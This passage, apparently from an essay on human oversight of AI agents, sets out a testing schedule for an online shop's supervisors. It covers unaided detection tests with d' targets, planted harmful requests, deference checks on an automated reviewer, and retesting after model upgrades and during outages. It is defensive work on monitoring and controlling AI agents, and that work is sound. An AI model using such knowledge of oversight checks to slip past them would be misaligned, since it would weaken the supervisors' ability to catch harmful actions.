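An opinion piece from the World Economic Forum calls for rules that require overseers to show they can override the system and to do structured practice without it. It also suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. That standard is sensible for someone who has to take over, but it may be too strict for someone who only has to catch errors, since an editor can spot a bad chapter without being able to write a good one. A test with planted errors measures the ability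 an approver needs, so it would be a better basis for a legal minimum than hours of practice or the ability to do the whole job.

### A schedule for one deployment

Suppose the online shop has grown to six supervisors. Each answers about 20 requests a day concerning customer records, refunds and messages to customers, and an automated reviewer handles the rest. The shop wants every supervisor able to catch 80% of harmful requests without the automated reviewer, while refusing no more than 10% of harmless ones. That requires a d′ of about 2.1.

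| When | What the shop does | What the results decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Each supervisor judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests without AI, in two one-hour sessions. A separate set with the reviewer's verdicts tests for deference. | Who may approve alone, and who needs training |
| First three months | The program plants two harmful requests a day across the team. Each supervisor spends half a day a month doing the agent's work without it. | Whether the team needs fewer requests, clearer ones or more practice |
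| Every quarter after that | The planted requests and unaided work continue. Supervisors repeat the 200-request test with new cases. | Whether half a day a month is enough |
| After each model upgrade | The shop suspends standing permissions, tests the agent and the reviewer on fresh cases, and adds the new model's mistakes to the planted requests. | When standing permissions can return |
| When the reviewer is unavailable | Reversible actions continue. Irreversible ones wait, unless delay would do more harm. | Which actions need a supervisor during the outage |

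All the numbers are starting points. With 200 cases, the score of a supervisor whose true ability is exactly at the target has a standard error of about 0.22 and would fall below 2.1 about half the time. The shop therefore retests anyone who scores between 1.7 and 2.1. Anyone below 1.7 works alongside a qualified supervisor until they pass. If the actions were more dangerous, the shop could require a score well above 2.1, so a weak supervisor would rarely pass by luck.

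If the team gets two planted requests a day, it sees about 40 a month. If it catches 32 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 65% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem, but each of the six supervisors sees only about seven planted requests a month, far too few to rank the supervisors against each other.

The half-days and quarterly tests take each supervisor about 14 hours a quarter, or roughly 3% of their working time. During the half-days, they write database commands and answer refund requests themselves, and a colleague checks the results.

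A model upgrade can change the mistakes the agent makes and the way it describes them. The shop's old test cases may be too easy, and an "always allow" that was safe with the previous model may not be safe with the new one. Supervisors need a short briefing on what has changed, just as reactor operators have to keep up with changes to their plant's design. If the upgrade also affects the automated reviewer, the shop should repeat the test for deference, since supervisors may have learned to trust a checker that no longer works the same way.

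During an outage, only supervisors who have passed the latest unaided test may approve irreversible actions alone. A supervisor who missed that quarter's practice works with a colleague who completed it. All supervisors may refuse more readily than usual. They take turns so that nobody answers a long stream of requests without a break.

The shop should rehearse this. Once a quarter, on an unannounced day, it can switch off the reviewer in a copy of its systems and send supervisors a mixture of harmless and planted requests. The drill may also expose ordinary problems, such as an outdated list of qualified supervisors or a refund that has to go out before anyone on the list starts work.
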